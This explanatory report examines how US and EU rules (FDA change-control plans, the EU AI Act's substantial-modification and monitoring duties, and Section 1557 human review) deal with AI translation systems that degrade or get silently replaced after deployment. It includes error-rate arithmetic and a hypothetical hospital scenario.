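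Devices that retrain themselves while in use seem to be rarer still. Around the end of 2024, MedTech Dive quoted an FDA official as saying that the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device.

### Noticing that a device has become worse

An update plan is of little use if nobody notices that the device needs an update. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in a changing environment. The agency asked how companies and hospitals detect such changes and what prompts them to investigate, but the request created no new duties.

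Makers already have to report harmful events, but the AHA, which represents American hospitals, told the agency that the reporting form has categories only for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. According to *AEGIS*, a gradual decline in performance isn't a reportable event. If a program that reads scans starts to miss 6% of tumours instead of 5%, each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error, and the increase becomes visible only when somebody counts the misses.

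Industry groups have urged the FDA to rely on its existing controls instead of creating a new monitoring framework (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, 2026). They have a point, since makers already need a quality system and procedures for correcting faults, but those procedures start only after somebody has recognised a fault. Congress has ordered the FDA to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices in use.

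The dilemma is sharper for generative AI, which writes text, including translations. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service knew of no FDA-authorised medical device that used it. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on such devices. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper sets no rules. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

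That tradeoff depends on how quickly monitoring can detect a change. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 6.8% takes about 1,260 new cases by the earlier formula, even if the old rate is known exactly. A hospital that uses a device on ten patients a week would need almost two and a half years. Pooling results from 50 such hospitals would cut this to less than three weeks, but someone would have to collect the results.

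### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems. These include AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for sensitive purposes listed in the Act. Before selling such a system, the *provider*, usually the developer, must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed purposes, the provider does this check itself.

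Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after any such modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes don't count as substantial when the provider decided on them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

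This resembles the American plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider might write that it will "keep the vocabulary current", which could cover almost any change and gives a regulator nothing to check. A description that a regulator could check might promise to retrain the system every three months on approved terms and release the result only if fewer than 1 sentence in 1,000 contains a serious error. In June 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a report by the think tank CERRE, noted that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

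Article 72 of the Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check whether it still meets the requirements. On paper this is closer to a duty to look for ageing than incident reporting is, because the provider can't simply wait for complaints. But the article doesn't state how large a decline is acceptable. The Act also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Machine translations reused as training data could cause that problem.

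None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed them. They will now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A system already on the market when the rules for its type take effect is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities eventually have to comply anyway. The exemption spares owners of old systems a sudden burden, but it also gives them a reason not to update those systems, whereas plans for changes are meant to encourage updates.

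### Is a translator a high-risk system?

The EU AI Act usually doesn't treat machine translation as high-risk, because translation is not on its list of high-risk uses. A tool that translates emails or menus therefore has no high-risk duties. The same model can have those duties in an asylum office, because the list includes AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications or judge the reliability of evidence.

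Even there, the Act exempts AI that does only preparatory work, and its introductory text gives translating initial documents as an example. AI that translates an applicant's letters before a caseworker reads them would therefore probably be exempt. The exemption is based on the assumption that such work has little influence on the decision. That is doubtful if the caseworker checks two statements for contradictions, because a mistranslated date can make an honest applicant seem unreliable.

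The same question arises in courts. The Act's list includes AI that helps a judge research or interpret facts and law, but a tool that translates an exhibit might count as preparatory. The list also includes AI that ranks emergency calls by urgency, but not AI that translates public storm warnings. The European Commission plans guidelines on how to classify systems, according to a separate list published through IPEX.

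In the United States, the FDA's rules cover only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress has excluded several kinds of software from that definition, including hospital administration programs. A tool that only translates letters is probably not a device either, since it neither diagnoses nor treats anyone. The most detailed rules on updates therefore don't apply to most translation systems in the United States or Europe.

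### A rule that checks each translation

American health care does have a rule specifically about machine translation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and the regulations under it cover patients who speak little English. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

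- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A letter telling a patient which drugs to take at home would easily qualify. The rule was still in the federal regulations on July 20, 2026.

It is less clear how soon the review must happen. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* reports that the health department wrote to hospitals that it should take place "as soon as practicable". That wording seems to allow hospitals to give a patient an unreviewed translation in an emergency and correct it later. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* calls the federal framework ambiguous and adds that states have their own requirements. It interprets the rules as allowing AI to assist a qualified translator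 but not replace one.

When the health department proposed the rule, it wrote that all the studies it had reviewed found machine translation's error rates too high for use in health care, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. One study from that period, *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong and colleagues, 2019), tested 100 sets of real instructions. Google Translate got 92% of the sentences right in Spanish and 81% in Chinese, and 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones contained errors that could have caused significant harm.

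For a letter of ten sentences, and assuming that errors are independent, the chance of at least one potentially harmful error would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in Spanish, and 1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57% in Chinese

In practice, errors probably cluster in the difficult letters, so the shares would be somewhat lower.

These figures are too old to describe current systems. Brewster and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT and Google Translate with professional translators on instructions for parents of sick children. Both did adequately in Spanish and Portuguese but worse in Haitian Creole. Today's models are probably better still, but the major errors in the 2026 WMT test are a reason not to assume that their translations of medical letters are safe. A hospital that wants a current figure for its own letters and languages will have to measure it.

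The Section 1557 rule avoids the regulator's dilemma because it doesn't approve any system. A person checks the text, so the protection doesn't lapse when the model changes, but a translator has to spend time on every critical document. The rule sets no error rate below which review becomes unnecessary, so it would still apply to a model that made one serious error in a million sentences.

### Courts, asylum and emergency warnings

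US immigration rules also hold a person responsible for the translation. Anyone who submits a foreign-language document must include a full English translation, and the translator must certify that it is complete and accurate and that he or she is competent to translate. An applicant could start from a machine's draft, but someone who knows both languages still has to sign the certification.

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal court in Kansas excluded drugs found in a car from evidence because the judge was not convinced that the driver had understood and agreed to the search. A state trooper had used Google Translate to ask the Spanish-speaking driver for permission, and nobody had checked the translation, which meant roughly "Can I find the car?" An online translator may word the same question differently a year later, so a court can examine the translation only if somebody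 recorded it.

Emergency warnings must go out too quickly for anyone to certify a translation first. In January 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission approved templates for mobile phone alerts in English and 13 other languages. People can check these templates long before an emergency, and the sender fills in details such as the place. Templates work for short, standard messages, but not for a forecaster's free text, which the National Weather Service translates with AI.

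### When a supplier replaces a hospital's model

Suppose a hospital translates discharge letters with a vendor's tool, which sends each letter to a language model on a separate supplier's servers. One weekend, the supplier replaces the model. The new model translates better on average and its letters read as fluently as before, but it sometimes turns "every other day" into "every day".

The table compares what would follow under different rules. The first two rows are hypothetical, because the tool is probably neither a medical device nor a high-risk system.

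| Rules | Who must notice | Who must retest | Where responsibility is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, if the tool were a medical device | The vendor | The vendor, probably for a new submission | How the vendor can test a change that the supplier doesn't announce |
| EU AI Act, if the tool were high-risk | The vendor, with the hospital's help | The vendor, if the modification is substantial | Whether the supplier's unplanned change counts as one |
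| Section 1557 | Nobody | Nobody, but a translator reviews each critical letter | Who checks texts that the hospital considers uncritical |
| No special rules | Whoever the contract names | Whoever the contract names | Everything that the contract leaves out |

An FDA plan would not help the vendor much unless it specifically covered the new model. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an authorised plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement". In its coverage of the agency's discussion paper, National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. That is hard when they know little about how the supplier built it. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On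 How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this lack of knowledge also makes it difficult to attribute an error to the device itself.

Under the EU Act, the hospital would have to follow the tool's instructions, monitor how it works and tell the vendor about risks. The Act also requires suppliers of general-purpose models to give up-to-date documentation to companies that build on them. That documentation goes to the vendor, so a nurse would not learn from it that the letters now come from a different model.

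Section 1557 protects the patient best in this case, provided the reviewer catches the mistake. To use invented numbers, suppose the old model made 8 serious errors a week in the hospital's letters, and the reviewer, who knew what errors to expect, caught 90% of them. The new model makes 16 a week in these particular letters, many of an unfamiliar kind, and the reviewer catches 60%.

| | Serious errors a week | Corrected | Reaching patients |
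|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8 | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| New model | 16 | 9.6 | 6.4 |

The reviewer's corrections rise by only a third, while eight times as many errors reach patients. A hospital that tracks only those corrections would probably miss the change, since a busy week could explain the rise. It would do better to have a second translator recheck a sample of the reviewed letters.

The hospital can also use its contract to settle most of the open questions. It can require the vendor to announce every new model, to keep the old one available for a few weeks, and to test both on the hospital's letters before switching. The hospital also has to assign someone on its staff to read the announcements. The vendor can keep such promises only if the model supplier makes similar ones, and a small vendor may not have the bargaining power to get those promises.
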